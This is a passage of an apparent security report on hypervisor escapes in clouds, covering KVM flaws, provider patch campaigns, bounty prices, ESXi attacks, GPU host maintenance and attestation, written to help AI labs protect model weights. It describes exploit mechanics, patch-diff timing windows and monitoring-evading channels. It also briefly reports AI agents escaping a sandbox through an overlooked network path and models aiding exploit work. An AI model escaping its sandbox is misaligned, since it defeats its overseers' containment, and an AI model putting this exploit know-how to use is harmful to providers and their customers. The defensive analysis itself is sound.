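Vercel ran these sandboxes on bare-metal servers rented from AWS, without AWS's hypervisor, so Vercel had to patch the kernel beneath its customers' machines. A lab that rents sandboxes from a company like Vercel depends on two providers, each patching different layers of the same server.

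CVE-2026-99312 gave an attacker much faster access. The processor uses a pointer to find each guest's memory table. When a reset signal stopped a virtual machine running inside a guest, KVM failed to restore the outer guest's pointer, leaving it set to a page the kernel had freed. Once the kernel reused that page, the guest could fill it with entries pointing to any memory on the host.

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security used the flaw from a DigitalOcean virtual machine to read about 127 GB of the host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). That test only read memory. Yomtov's team tested writing on its own AMD server, which had no other customers, and the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

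The processor leaks described earlier were mostly too slow to steal model weights. At two bytes per weight, 127 GB can hold a model with about 60 billion weights. A server usually runs a model from GPU memory, but the weights normally pass through main memory as the server loads them.

Programmers introduced this flaw in 2022 while fixing another problem with nested virtualization. Linux's security team rated it 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave it a preliminary rating of 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only crash the host. The DigitalOcean test contradicts that assumption. A provider that prioritized patches by Red Hat's rating might have delayed this one.

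### OVHcloud reboots its fleet

OVHcloud, a large French provider, received an alert about Januscape on the afternoon of 7 July, a day after publication. *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026) reports that the company had to fix tens of thousands of hosts, which held about one million virtual machines. When its staff tested the attack on an unpatched host, the host crashed in about two minutes. A crash on one of its cheaper shared hosts could take down several hundred customers' machines.

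The company considered five options:

1. Wait for Linux distributions to release fixed kernels. OVHcloud could not control how long that would take.
2. Install a live patch. OVHcloud would have had to allow changes to a running kernel, which would have weakened its protection against tampering, and it feared making hosts unstable.
3. Turn off nested virtualization. This would have blocked the attack, but OVHcloud did not know which customers used the feature and needed it for its own live migrations.
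4. Move every guest to a patched host by live migration. This would have taken months.
5. Add the fix to its own kernels and reboot every host.

OVHcloud chose the last option. It had a patched kernel and its executives' approval by the same evening, and it began rebooting hosts in Sydney on 8 July. It installed the new kernel on hosts before their scheduled reboots, so that any host an attacker crashed in the meantime would restart with the fix.

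The company did not ask customers for consent, because agreeing on a time with each one would have left most hosts vulnerable for weeks. It tried to avoid rebooting two hosts at once if they held machines from the same customer project, but did not guarantee this. It also paused a region's reboots if too many hosts failed to come back online.

On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts did not come back on their own. Some virtual machines stayed off because two control programs conflicted. Several others had corrupted data, probably because the reboot interrupted a write to disk. OVHcloud then extended the time allowed for an orderly shutdown to 60 seconds. In Paris, two control systems blocked each other for about two hours. A training job saving a checkpoint during one of these reboots could have lost that checkpoint and the work since the previous one.

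At first, OVHcloud did not put up a public status page, to avoid revealing the order of the reboots. It posted notices in its support portal for affected customers and emailed those who paid for higher levels of support. In one region, it had not contacted almost 90,000 customers, and it avoided mass emails there because they would have produced too many support requests. On the third day, it added a status page and a login banner for affected customers. Even so, some customers learned of the reboot only when their machines went down.

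Levrard argues that saying more would have led some customers to try the published attack on unpatched hosts. That may be true of curious customers, but the attack program was already public. OVHcloud could have given each customer a few hours' warning without revealing the patching order for the whole fleet, and a lab could have used that time to save its work.

OVHcloud finished on "day 11", which is 17 July if 7 July was day 1. The same account lists the last regions under 13 to 19 July, but also describes a one-week operation. The one-week figure may refer to the main wave of reboots.

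### DigitalOcean's live patches

DigitalOcean live-patched most of its hosts against Januscape. Several hundred had older kernels, so it moved customers off them, upgraded them or prepared a separate patch, according to a summary of Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice*. It had covered its whole fleet eight days after disclosure.

OVHcloud took only about three days longer than DigitalOcean, apparently with a much larger fleet. The effect on customers differed more, since DigitalOcean reported no impact and OVHcloud rebooted its customers' machines. OVHcloud had a reasonable security argument for forbidding live changes to its kernels, but the ban left it with no quick way to fix a flaw like this without rebooting.

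Some small hosting firms turned off nested virtualization. In the forum thread *Zapscape KVM escape exploit*, one provider offered refunds to customers who could no longer use its service because of the change.

EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) set a firmer deadline. It gave members of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, until 15 July to patch, block the attack or shut down the affected services, or risk suspension. OVHcloud would have missed that date unless it had blocked the attack some other way. Its customers had no comparable deadline to hold it to.

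### Counting from the public fix

Anyone can read a Linux fix once it is in the main version of the kernel. Developers then copy it into the stable versions that most servers run, and distributions such as Debian build their own packages from those versions. The dates for CVE-2026-99312 show how long this can take.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report | Days since the public fix |
|---|---|---|---|
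| 21 October | KVM's maintainers learn of the flaw | 0 | – |
| 2 November | They merge the fix | 12 | 0 |
| 17 November | Fixed stable kernels come out | 27 | 15 |
| 18 November | Terra Security publishes its research | 28 | 16 |
| 21 November | Debian's stable releases still lack the fix | 31 | 19 |

The last entry comes from KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*. A provider waiting for Debian's kernel remained vulnerable for three days after the research appeared and 19 days after attackers could first have read the fix. The provider could have turned off nested virtualization in the meantime, but that also requires a reboot if guests are running.

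Januscape and Zapscape had similar gaps between the public fix and disclosure. The developers merged the Januscape fix on 19 June, 17 days before disclosure, and the Zapscape fix on 21 July, 16 days before TuxCare records its publication. DigitalOcean was exposed to Januscape for 25 days counting from the public fix, rather than eight counting from disclosure. OVHcloud was exposed for about 28 days rather than 11.

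A fix can reveal a flaw because an attacker can compare the old and new code, see which check the developers added and work out what happens without it. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) gives the title of the Januscape fix as "Fix shadow paging use-after-free due to unexpected role". The title showed attackers the type of mistake and roughly where to find it. In 2014, people who guessed that Amazon was rebooting because of Xen still had to search the whole program for the flaw.

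An attacker would still have to notice the fix among many routine changes and turn it into a working attack. Merging the fix early also gives distributions time to prepare before the announcement. Debian, for example, released its Januscape update on 5 July, a day before disclosure. But providers outside the private discussions may not realise that a change is urgent. For the September Arm flaw, they may have been unaware of the urgency for two months, since a link to the maintainer's review of the patch is dated July and Kim disclosed the flaw on 16 September.

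### What the largest clouds told customers

The largest clouds can learn of KVM flaws early because they employ some of the people who find and fix them. In March 2026, two Amazon engineers, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, found another use-after-free in the shadow code by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026) records that they told Linux's security team on 4 March, copying in Sean Christopherson, a KVM maintainer at Google, and that the patch became public on the 29th. Amazon therefore had at least 25 days to protect its own hosts before outsiders could read the fix.

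Google published a bulletin on Januscape on 6 July, the day of disclosure. It was then installing live patches across its hosts and told customers they did not need to do anything. On 7 August, a day after the Zapscape disclosure, Google announced that it had already live-patched all affected hosts. It gave no completion date for the Januscape patches and said only that the Zapscape patches were finished by 7 August.

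Google Cloud's general bulletins up to 7 August do not mention ITScape, and those from 16 September to 28 October do not mention the September Arm flaw or PwnEscape. Google Cloud may not have been exposed to PwnEscape, at least on newer machines that handle networking on separate hardware. As with Safe RET, customers could not tell why the bulletins omitted these flaws.

Amazon Linux's page on Januscape lists some fixed kernels as released between 20 and 27 July and others as pending. These kernels are for the operating system that customers install on their own machines, so the dates do not show when AWS fixed its hosts. PwnEscape should not have worked against AWS's own hypervisor, which has no network software. Microsoft's Azure hosts run Hyper-V, so the KVM flaws should not have affected them.

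None of the published demonstrations attacked a GPU server. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine* (2026) lists Intel processors for Google's A3 and A4 GPU machines and for its v5p machines, which use Google's own AI chips. Google's Januscape warning covered Intel hosts that support nested virtualization but did not list machine types. As with other escapes, a lab's shared login servers and small inference jobs were more exposed than training runs that filled whole hosts.

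Google's A4X and A4X Max machines combine NVIDIA GPUs with Arm processors, so the two Arm flaws are relevant to them. Google sells the A4X Max as bare metal, so a tenant there has no Google hypervisor to escape from. It is less clear whether ITScape affected the A4X. Google published bulletins in January and June 2026 on other Arm flaws that affected the A4X, so it might have done the same for ITScape if the A4X had been vulnerable, but a lab would still need to ask Google.

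### How much AI contributed

Pwn.ai found its first lead on PwnEscape within three days of starting work on Vercel's challenge. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the kernel's source code, suggest possible attacks and challenge the team's assumptions. Pwn.ai's own software recorded failed experiments so that the model could build on them over long sessions. People chose to investigate whether the kernel could change a packet after checking it, which led to the flaw, and they tested the results on real machines.

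The three days covered only the first leak, and turning it into a full escape came later. Pwn.ai sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in making its product look good. It did not report how long the same people would have taken without the model. Still, it found a serious flaw in code many people had already examined, on a system it considered unusually well protected.

AI may help attackers more with exploiting flaws than with finding them. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If a model can turn a public fix into a working attack within days, the 16 or 17 days between the fix and its announcement could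 give an attacker enough time.

The number of escapes published in 2026 is weaker evidence of AI's influence. Kim reported four of the six, and three of the year's flaws, counting Amazon's March discovery, were in the same old shadow code. Researchers often look harder at code after someone finds a serious mistake in it, and fuzzing found such mistakes long before language models could.

Companies can watch for misuse and block customers when they run the models themselves, but not once someone has downloaded a model. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, by around March 2027 attackers could privately run a model about as capable as the one pwn.ai used in August 2026. OVHcloud expects more kernel flaws in the coming months and says it will have to repeat its emergency reboots.

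## What hypervisor escapes sell for, and where they have been used

Hyunwoo Kim reported Januscape to Google, and Paulos Yibelo reported PwnEscape to Vercel. Both companies pay bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws so they can be fixed. Other researchers demonstrate escapes at contests for prize money. Some sell exploits (programs that use a flaw) to brokers, who pass them to governments and other buyers who want them kept secret. The bounties, prizes and broker prices give a rough idea of who could afford to attack a cloud host.

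### Bounties from Google, Microsoft and Vercel

Google launched its kvmCTF programme in June 2024. Participants book time on a guest that runs alone on its host and try to attack the host through a previously unknown KVM flaw. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any address in memory, $50,000 for reading any address and $20,000 for a crash. The top reward was still $250,000 in July 2026, when Kim disclosed Januscape. Google paid that amount for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

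kvmCTF participants give Google the details of a vulnerability only after Linux's developers have released a fix, so the program should not add to the head start that Google's cloud gets from employing KVM developers.

Microsoft pays between $5,000 and $250,000 for flaws in Hyper-V, under terms it last revised in December 2025. A researcher who finds a way out of a guest earns $200,000 for a clear report and another $50,000 if it includes a working exploit, so most of the money is for finding and explaining the flaw.

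Both companies pay much less for exploits that read memory than for exploits that take control. Microsoft offers at most $25,000 for obtaining sensitive information from the host or another guest, a tenth of its top reward. An attacker who can only read memory could still steal an AI lab's passwords or weights, though the pricing makes sense for a company worried about losing control of its servers. The CVE-2026-99312 test on DigitalOcean, which only read memory, is the kind of attack for which both companies pay less.

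Vercel's challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and offered up to $1 million in total, with rewards set by the harm to customers. Vercel (2026) offered its maximum of $50,000 for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. According to Yibelo, PwnEscape was the only finding that Vercel rated critical. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the discovery on 3 October. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) cites a press report that the company paid the full $50,000.

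kvmCTF pays only for flaws in KVM itself, so it would probably have paid nothing for PwnEscape, which was a mistake in Linux's networking code. The programme also excludes QEMU, Techzine reported, so a flaw like VENOM would not qualify either, although both flaws would be as useful to an attacker as one in KVM.

### Contest prizes and broker offers

The best-known contest is Pwn2Own. The Zero Day Initiative runs it and passes the winning flaws to the software's makers. For the Berlin contest in May 2026, it offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, $150,000 for one from VMware's ESXi and $250,000 for one from Hyper-V Client, the desktop version of Microsoft's hypervisor. Contestants could win additional prizes on KVM and ESXi.

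At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2026, STARLabs SG won $200,000 for an ESXi exploit and nobody claimed the Hyper-V prize, according to the technology site anintent. The official results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) put STARLabs second overall with $242,500, which fits that account. A year earlier, the Zero Day Initiative paid another team $40,000 for an escape from VirtualBox, which people mostly use on their own computers.

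Brokers publish fewer prices, but in March 2019 one of them, Zerodium, offered up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V. That offer is more than seven years old, so it is a poor guide to current prices. Brokers may also pay in instalments and stop if the maker fixes the flaw, leaving the seller with less than the advertised sum.

| Buyer | Target | Top price for a full escape | Date of the figure |
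|---|---|---|---|
| Google (kvmCTF) | KVM | $250,000 | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Hyper-V | $250,000 | December 2025 |
| Vercel | Its own sandboxes | $50,000 | August 2026 |
| Pwn2Own | Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | May 2026 |
| Pwn2Own | ESXi | $150,000, plus any additional prize | May 2026 |
| Pwn2Own | KVM | $50,000, plus any additional prize | May 2026 |
| Zerodium (broker) | ESXi or Hyper-V | $500,000 | March 2019 |

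### What a price can show

Google's top reward for a KVM escape is five times Pwn2Own's basic prize. KVM is equally hard to attack in both programmes, so most of the gap is presumably because Google runs its cloud on KVM and has more to lose from an escape.

Prices within one contest are easier to compare, because the same organiser sets them under the same rules. The Zero Day Initiative offered more for Hyper-V escapes than for KVM escapes, probably because it expected them to be rarer or wanted them more. Nobody claimed the Hyper-V prize, but this is only weak evidence that such escapes are rare, because someone with an escape that also worked on the server version of Hyper-V could have earned the same $250,000 from Microsoft without entering a contest.

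The price of an exploit can also differ from the cost of developing it. In August 2026 the security company XBOW used AI agents to build an attack on Google's Chrome browser, for which Google paid a $250,000 reward. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models a team of four would have needed six to nine months to do what took XBOW six days. For that team, the reward would come to about $7,000 to $10,000 per person per month, an ordinary salary. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it benefits from this comparison, and Chrome is a different target from a hypervisor. But if AI lowers the cost of hypervisor escapes similarly, bounties set before the change will overstate what an attacker has to spend.

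AI does not yet make escapes easy for everyone. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an open-weight model without safeguards attack the company's sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape.

A government with its own researchers may pay only their salaries, never the market price for an escape, and it can use one exploit against many targets until someone fixes the flaw. Even a government that had to buy an escape for $500,000 would spend far less than a leading AI lab spends on training a model, so the price is unlikely to deter a state that wants a lab's weights.

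None of these prices shows that an exploit works on a large cloud. Microsoft designed its bounty around server hosting like Azure's, but the bounty covers versions of Windows that anyone can install. The kvmCTF host has no second customer whose data a participant could steal. An attacker on a real cloud might have to adapt the exploit to the provider's modified software, and would need to get a virtual machine onto the same host as the victim. Bounties and prizes do not cover that second task, which could be expensive if the victim's machines are spread over thousands of hosts.

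### The attacks on VMware ESXi

Attackers have used escapes against ESXi, a VMware hypervisor that companies mostly install on their own servers. On 4 March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three flaws that Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center had reported, and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited them. Neither company named a victim.

The attacker needed administrator rights inside a guest and could then combine the three flaws:

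1. CVE-2025-22226 leaked memory from the host program that runs the guest, which helped the attacker find a target within it.
2. CVE-2025-22224 let the attacker run code in that program.
3. CVE-2025-22225 let the attacker write from that program into the hypervisor's kernel and take over the host.

In January 2026, the security firm Huntress described one such attack, which it had stopped the month before at an unnamed organisation. The attackers probably got in through a SonicWall VPN. They used a domain administrator's account to move around the network, then ran escape tools that Huntress believed exploited the same three flaws. Huntress thought the attack could have ended in ransomware.

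Folder names in the tools contained simplified Chinese text and dates from November 2023 and February 2024. Folder names are easy to fake, but if the dates are right, someone was building these tools more than a year before Broadcom released its patches. The exploit may not have worked that early. Attackers were still using the tools nine months after the patches came out, presumably because many companies had not installed them.

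The tools were also built to be hard to notice. Once on the host, they could take commands from a guest over VSOCK, a direct channel between guest and host. This traffic never crosses the network, so a company that monitors only its network would miss it.

In February 2026 the US agency CISA recorded that ransomware attackers had used CVE-2025-22225. An escape is useful for ransomware because an attacker who controls an ESXi host can encrypt every virtual machine on it at once.

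VMware patched more critical flaws in November 2026. *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some could let an attacker run code on ESX (formerly ESXi) hosts. It is unclear whether anyone exploited these flaws before the patches. Another flaw let attackers bypass the login to vCenter, the program administrators use to manage many hosts. An attacker who controls vCenter can send commands to those hosts and may not need a hypervisor escape.

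Most ESXi customers, unlike public cloud tenants, can install the patches themselves. They can also hire a firm such as Huntress to investigate an attack. But an attacker normally has to break into a company's network before reaching one of its ESXi guests, whereas anyone with a payment card can rent a guest on a public cloud.

### The missing reports from the largest clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have confirmed any attack in which someone escaped from a virtual machine through the companies' hypervisors. The cases at Vercel and DigitalOcean were tests by researchers. Attackers may rarely need an escape, or may have used escapes that nobody detected or reported.

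There is good evidence that attackers have easier routes than hypervisor escapes. The intruders in the Huntress case used a remote login and an administrator's account before they tried an escape. Vercel wrote that AI agents running hostile code do not have to break out of a virtual machine if its designers have overlooked one network path. OpenAI's agents had got out through such a path, and pwn.ai found a separate route past Vercel's network controls while working on PwnEscape.

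Stolen credentials also let an attacker choose the victim. A password for a lab's storage account works wherever the storage is, while a hypervisor escape gives access to whichever customers are on the host.

Google seems to take other routes into its cloud as seriously as hypervisor escapes. In late October 2026 it offered $250,000, the same as for a full KVM escape, for research showing how to gain full administrative control through a flaw in its cloud's design, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*. The rules exclude common attack methods, such as using other people's passwords, according to Antipov (2026), in *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000*.

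But a provider could also miss an escape, as AWS and Google missed the L1TF Reloaded tests. CVE-2026-99312 could be equally hard to spot because the host's software does not handle each read, so it would have nothing to log unless the provider had built a special check. A provider that learned of the flaw in November 2026 might be unable to tell whether anyone had exploited it since it entered the code in 2022.

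Outsiders can't fill this gap. In July 2026 UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* told the university's administrators that there were no known attacks using Januscape. But a university can check only its own servers, not Amazon's or Google's hosts. Only the provider can examine those, and it has commercial reasons not to publicise what it finds. This difference in access may partly explain why the public record for ESXi differs from that for the large clouds.

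Some attacks should be easier to notice. Januscape usually crashed the host, so an attacker refining the exploit on a live cloud would probably have caused a series of unexplained failures, which providers investigate. A careful attacker could avoid this by practising on a private server, if the cloud's software was close enough to the public version.

Ordinary criminals have not been caught using a hypervisor escape in a large cloud, probably because they want money and can get it by easier routes, such as stolen passwords. The lack of reports is much less reassuring about a state that wants one lab's model weights. Such an attacker might use an escape only a few times, to avoid exposing it, and only to read memory, which is the kind of attack a provider is least likely to detect.

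## Host maintenance on GPU servers that cannot be moved live

DigitalOcean used live migration to avoid interrupting customers when it rebooted servers for Safe RET. Google Cloud and Azure cannot live-migrate GPU machines, so a host update that needs a reboot also stops any training job running on the machine. The provider decides how much warning the lab gets and whether the lab can postpone the interruption.

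### How a virtual machine moves between hosts

For an ordinary virtual machine, Google Cloud works roughly as follows:

1. It picks a second host, sets up an empty virtual machine there and opens an authenticated connection between the two.
2. It copies the guest's memory while the guest keeps running, and records which pages (small blocks of memory) the guest changes in the meantime.
3. It copies the changed pages again. Each round is normally shorter than the last, because the guest has had less time to change anything.
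4. When more rounds would gain little, it pauses the guest and sends whatever is left. The pause is typically much shorter than a second.
5. The guest resumes on the second host. For a short time, the first host forwards network traffic that still arrives at the old location.

Live migration works only if the guest changes its memory more slowly than the network can copy it. Otherwise each round of copying leaves as much memory to transfer as the one before, and the guest's final pause grows. Microsoft does not guarantee that live migration will succeed, but more than 90% of the virtual machines on Azure are eligible for it.

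Most of Google's confidential VMs cannot be moved live either, so a lab that encrypts its login servers' memory to protect it from the host may have to accept more frequent interruptions.

### What a GPU server adds

Providers usually assign a GPU directly to the guest, because passing every request through the hypervisor would slow the GPU down. The hypervisor can track changes that the guest's processor makes to memory, but the GPU and network card also write to that memory directly. Unless the hardware records those writes, the hypervisor may send an out-of-date copy of the memory to the new server without detecting the error.

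The GPU also has its own memory, queued work and half-finished calculations. The hypervisor cannot save all of this and reload it on another GPU without support from the GPU's maker.

Training machines are also harder to move because they use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server's network card read and write another server's memory without involving either processor. Each GPU in Microsoft's ND H100 v5 machines has an RDMA network connection. The network cards store information about their connections and which memory each connected server may use. If one server moved, the provider would have to rebuild its connections with all the others while the job was running. Google does not migrate its H4D machines, which use RDMA but have no GPUs, because migration would badly hurt performance. It considers restarting from a checkpoint better.

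The provider also needs a free, identical server. Finding room takes planning even for ordinary machines. *Keeping a Hypervisor Fleet Up to Date with Minimal Customer Disruption* (Kutlay, 2026) describes how the cloud company Akamai schedules host updates and migrations together, to avoid updating too many hosts at once or moving too many of one customer's machines. At OVHcloud, migrating every guest would have taken months.

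Spare GPU servers are harder to find, and some have to be in the same rack as the server they replace. Microsoft builds its GB300 machines in racks of 18, with very fast links between all 72 GPUs in the rack. A free machine in another rack would lack those links, so it could not fully replace one of them.

### How long the copy would take

Suppose a provider solved all of these problems except copying the GPU memory. Microsoft offers a machine with eight H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory, or 640 GB in total. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, so the machine can send 3,200 gigabits, or 400 GB, per second. Copying the GPU memory would take at least 1.6 seconds over these links, or at least 51 seconds over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link, an assumed speed for the provider's ordinary network.

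Copying most of the memory before pausing the machine would not help much, because each training step typically changes all the model's weights and replaces the intermediate results. The early copy would soon be out of date, so the machine would have to stay paused for nearly the whole transfer.

Pausing one server would also hold up the rest of a synchronous training job. Each GPU works on a different part of the data, and all of them must combine their results before starting the next step. In a job with 128 of these servers, a 51-second pause would waste about 14.5 GPU-hours, only about 0.1 of them on the paused server. A longer pause might also make the training software treat the server as failed and end the job.

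Even so, 51 seconds would be far better than a full restart. Stopping all 1,024 GPUs for 20 minutes, the time per interruption assumed earlier for a 64-machine job, would waste about 340 GPU-hours. Saving the GPU's state and rebuilding its connections are therefore bigger obstacles than raw copying speed.

### Virtual GPUs and movable jobs

Live migration already works for some smaller GPU guests. On certain hypervisors, including VMware's, NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software can move a running guest together with its share of a GPU. Companies often use such guests as remote desktops. Support is uneven, though. In a forum post titled *GPU-P Live Migration fails in Hyper-V 2025 cluster with NVIDIA A16 cards*, a user could not get a similar feature to work on Microsoft's hypervisor, possibly because of a configuration error. Even a working version would move only a share of a 16 GB GPU, rather than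 eight large GPUs exchanging data with a thousand others.

A provider can also move the job instead of the virtual machine. In 2022 Microsoft researchers described Singularity, a scheduler for the company's worldwide fleet of AI chips. It can pause a training job, save its state and resume it from the same point on other servers, even in another region. This requires Microsoft to control the software between the job and the GPU. A lab that rents whole machines normally controls that software itself, so it has to rely on its own checkpoints.

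### Notice, timing and local data

The providers' maintenance rules differ considerably. The table compares the three hyperscalers with CoreWeave, which rents GPU servers mainly to AI companies. The Google column covers the company's main training machines, from the eight-GPU A3 High to the A4X Max.

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual notice | 90 days | 14 days (figure from about 2020) | About a month | At least 24 hours for critical maintenance |
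| Can the customer start early? | Yes | Sometimes, by rebooting | Yes | Not specified |
| Can the customer delay? | No | Some events, up to a deadline | Until the self-service period ends | Some work, until a protected job ends |
| Data on local disks | Kept, though Google's guidance conflicts | Kept in a reboot, lost in a stop | Can be lost | Not specified |
| Urgent security work | Usually much less notice | Possibly less notice and no delay | Can override the customer's choice | Possibly no notice |

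Google gives by far the longest notice, 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*. Its final warning comes an hour ahead for most GPU machines but only ten minutes ahead for the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra. Google then allows 60 seconds for a clean shutdown before forcing one. A lab that cannot save a checkpoint within ten minutes on those three machine types has to plan around the scheduled time instead of waiting for the final warning.

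Google Cloud's *Monitor and plan for a host maintenance event* defines the "canReschedule" field in Google's notices as permission to start the maintenance early, though the name sounds like a right to delay it. Another field gives the latest time to which the maintenance can be moved, and in Google's examples this is at most one second after the scheduled start.

Starting maintenance early can still be useful. According to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations*, customers with reserved capacity can begin with their unused servers. A lab with spare servers could have those patched, save a checkpoint of its job and restart it there. For some reservations, Google Cloud also lets customers choose to have servers maintained together, which suits a synchronous job, or on separate schedules.

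AWS decides case by case whether customers can delay maintenance. According to AWS's *Reschedule a scheduled event for an EC2 instance*, customers can move only events that have a deadline, and only up to that deadline. They can also set weekly windows for reboots and stops. AWS seems to have given a notice period only in an old answer on its support forum, *What is a typical lead time for EC2 scheduled event?*, which says 14 days, with a possible extension of another 14.

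Since May 2025, some AWS customers have been able to end a pending event by rebooting early, which moves the machine to other hardware. According to AWS's *Announcing customer-initiated reboot migrations for EC2 Scheduled Events* (2025), this is on by default only for Nitro machines without local disks. The default excludes the eight-GPU P5 because it has local disks.

On Azure, customers can start the maintenance themselves during a self-service period, which moves their machine to an updated host but erases its temporary disk. After that period, Microsoft chooses the time. According to Microsoft's *Managing VM updates with Maintenance Configurations*, customers with a whole host to themselves can delay updates for up to 35 days, but only if the updates need no restart. This option may not cover GPU machines, so a lab should ask whether its own qualify.

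CoreWeave's rule depends on the job rather than the date. Its customers run jobs through Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to servers, and can label the jobs that CoreWeave may interrupt. For some kinds of maintenance, CoreWeave waits for unlabeled jobs to finish. For less severe hardware and software faults, it stops sending new work to the server and normally waits for the current job to end before rebooting. A program that keeps crashing and restarting counts as running, so it can delay a repair indefinitely.

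Google's guidance is inconsistent on whether data on local disks survives host maintenance. Its table for the A3, A4 and A4X machines says it does, but a general Google Cloud page on GPU maintenance says customers cannot recover the data.

### More control, longer exposure

Letting customers delay maintenance protects a training run from interruption, but it also leaves the host unpatched for longer. If a flaw is public and its fix needs a reboot, a host could stay vulnerable under the ordinary rules for 90 days at Google, 28 days at AWS if the old forum figures still hold, or about a month at Azure. At CoreWeave, a two-month job might delay the reboot by two months if customers can defer that kind of maintenance. By comparison, EGI gave its research centres nine days from disclosure to deal with Januscape.

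Providers have ways to act sooner on a serious flaw. Google installed live patches against Januscape and Zapscape, so it did not need to give notice. For urgent updates that require a stop, it gives customers as much warning as it can, usually much less than for scheduled work. Customers can raise the notice for emergency hardware repairs from a few hours to seven days, but Google does not promise this for security fixes.

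In an announcement from about 2020, Microsoft reserved the right to override a customer's chosen maintenance window, as a last resort, if there is a high-severity security problem. CoreWeave can begin unplanned maintenance without notice when a security problem puts its platform or customers' data at risk.

The risk of delaying host maintenance depends on who else can run code on the host. If a training run has its servers to itself and the lab trusts the code in its own guest, waiting a few days for a convenient checkpoint may be reasonable. The delay is riskier if the guest runs programs written by the lab's models.

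A small virtual machine running inference on a shared GPU server is in a worse position, because other customers use the same server and the provider may be unable to move the virtual machine live. If one customer can delay the host's reboot, the others could remain exposed without knowing why. It would make more sense to let customers choose the reboot time on hosts they have to themselves, and to patch shared hosts quickly.

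Large customers can negotiate different terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare-metal servers, lists the reasons CoreWeave may suspend service. These include planned outages that both companies have agreed to, but the list gives CoreWeave no general right to stop the servers for security reasons. The *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave limit or suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or to protect its systems.

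OpenAI's terms give OpenAI more control over downtime, while Meta's would let CoreWeave install an urgent fix without waiting for agreement. Each contract also has a separate maintenance policy, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Which fix is in the update?

None of the four providers appears to identify the security fix in its routine maintenance notices. Google attaches a reason code, but the codes for planned work distinguish only between general infrastructure and network updates. Its emergency codes describe hardware faults such as an overheated GPU or a failed disk. A notice that CoreWeave (2025) posted for one of its data centres mentioned "firmware updates on several networking devices" without giving a reason. Notices from AWS and Microsoft were just as vague before Spectre and Meltdown became public.

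During an embargo, a provider may have to leave the CVE number out of its maintenance notices. Once the flaw is public, the provider could add the number to any notice for work that is still pending. Without it, a lab that can stop its workloads either today or in a month cannot tell whether waiting would delay a routine update or a fix for a flaw that attackers can already exploit. A security bulletin from around the same date would not normally show which maintenance event contained the fix.

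OpenAI may be able to find out more, because its contract requires CoreWeave to provide all the information it has about the cause of a suspension, unless the law forbids it. Read literally, this could include the security flaw behind a planned outage. An embargo is usually an agreement between companies rather than a law, so CoreWeave could be obliged to tell OpenAI about a flaw it has agreed to keep secret.

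## Checking a host's patch level by attestation

A provider's maintenance notices rarely identify the fix a host has received. On some machines, a lab can get part of this information from the processor through attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which firmware and software it has loaded. Clouds offer this mainly on confidential VMs, which keep their memory hidden from the host. AMD's technology for confidential VMs is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

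### From a fused secret to a signed report

On an AMD server, a small security processor inside the main chip produces the statement, called an attestation report. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the steps:

1. As the guest starts, the security processor hashes its initial memory page by page. The result, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single byte.
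2. The guest requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own. These can include a random number from the lab, which proves that the report is new.
3. The security processor adds the measurement and the versions of its firmware and microcode, then signs the report. It derives the signing key from a secret that AMD fused into the chip and from those version numbers.
4. The lab runs a program elsewhere, called a verifier, which fetches AMD's certificate for the key and checks the signature.
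5. The verifier compares the measurement and versions with the lab's policy, such as a minimum microcode version.

The link between the key and the version stops old firmware from passing as new. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that each part of the firmware has a version from 0 to 255. For version v, the chip hashes the secret 255 − v times, so a newer version needs fewer rounds. A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. New firmware can therefore work out an older version's key, but an attacker who steals an old key cannot work out a newer one.

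### Where each report shows a patch level

| Attestation report | Information about patching |
|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Versions of the security processor's firmware and the microcode |
| Intel TDX | Security versions of the microcode and of the TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential VMs |
| Amazon Nitro | None about the host; it contains hashes of the customer's own software |
| NVIDIA GPU | Versions and measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver |

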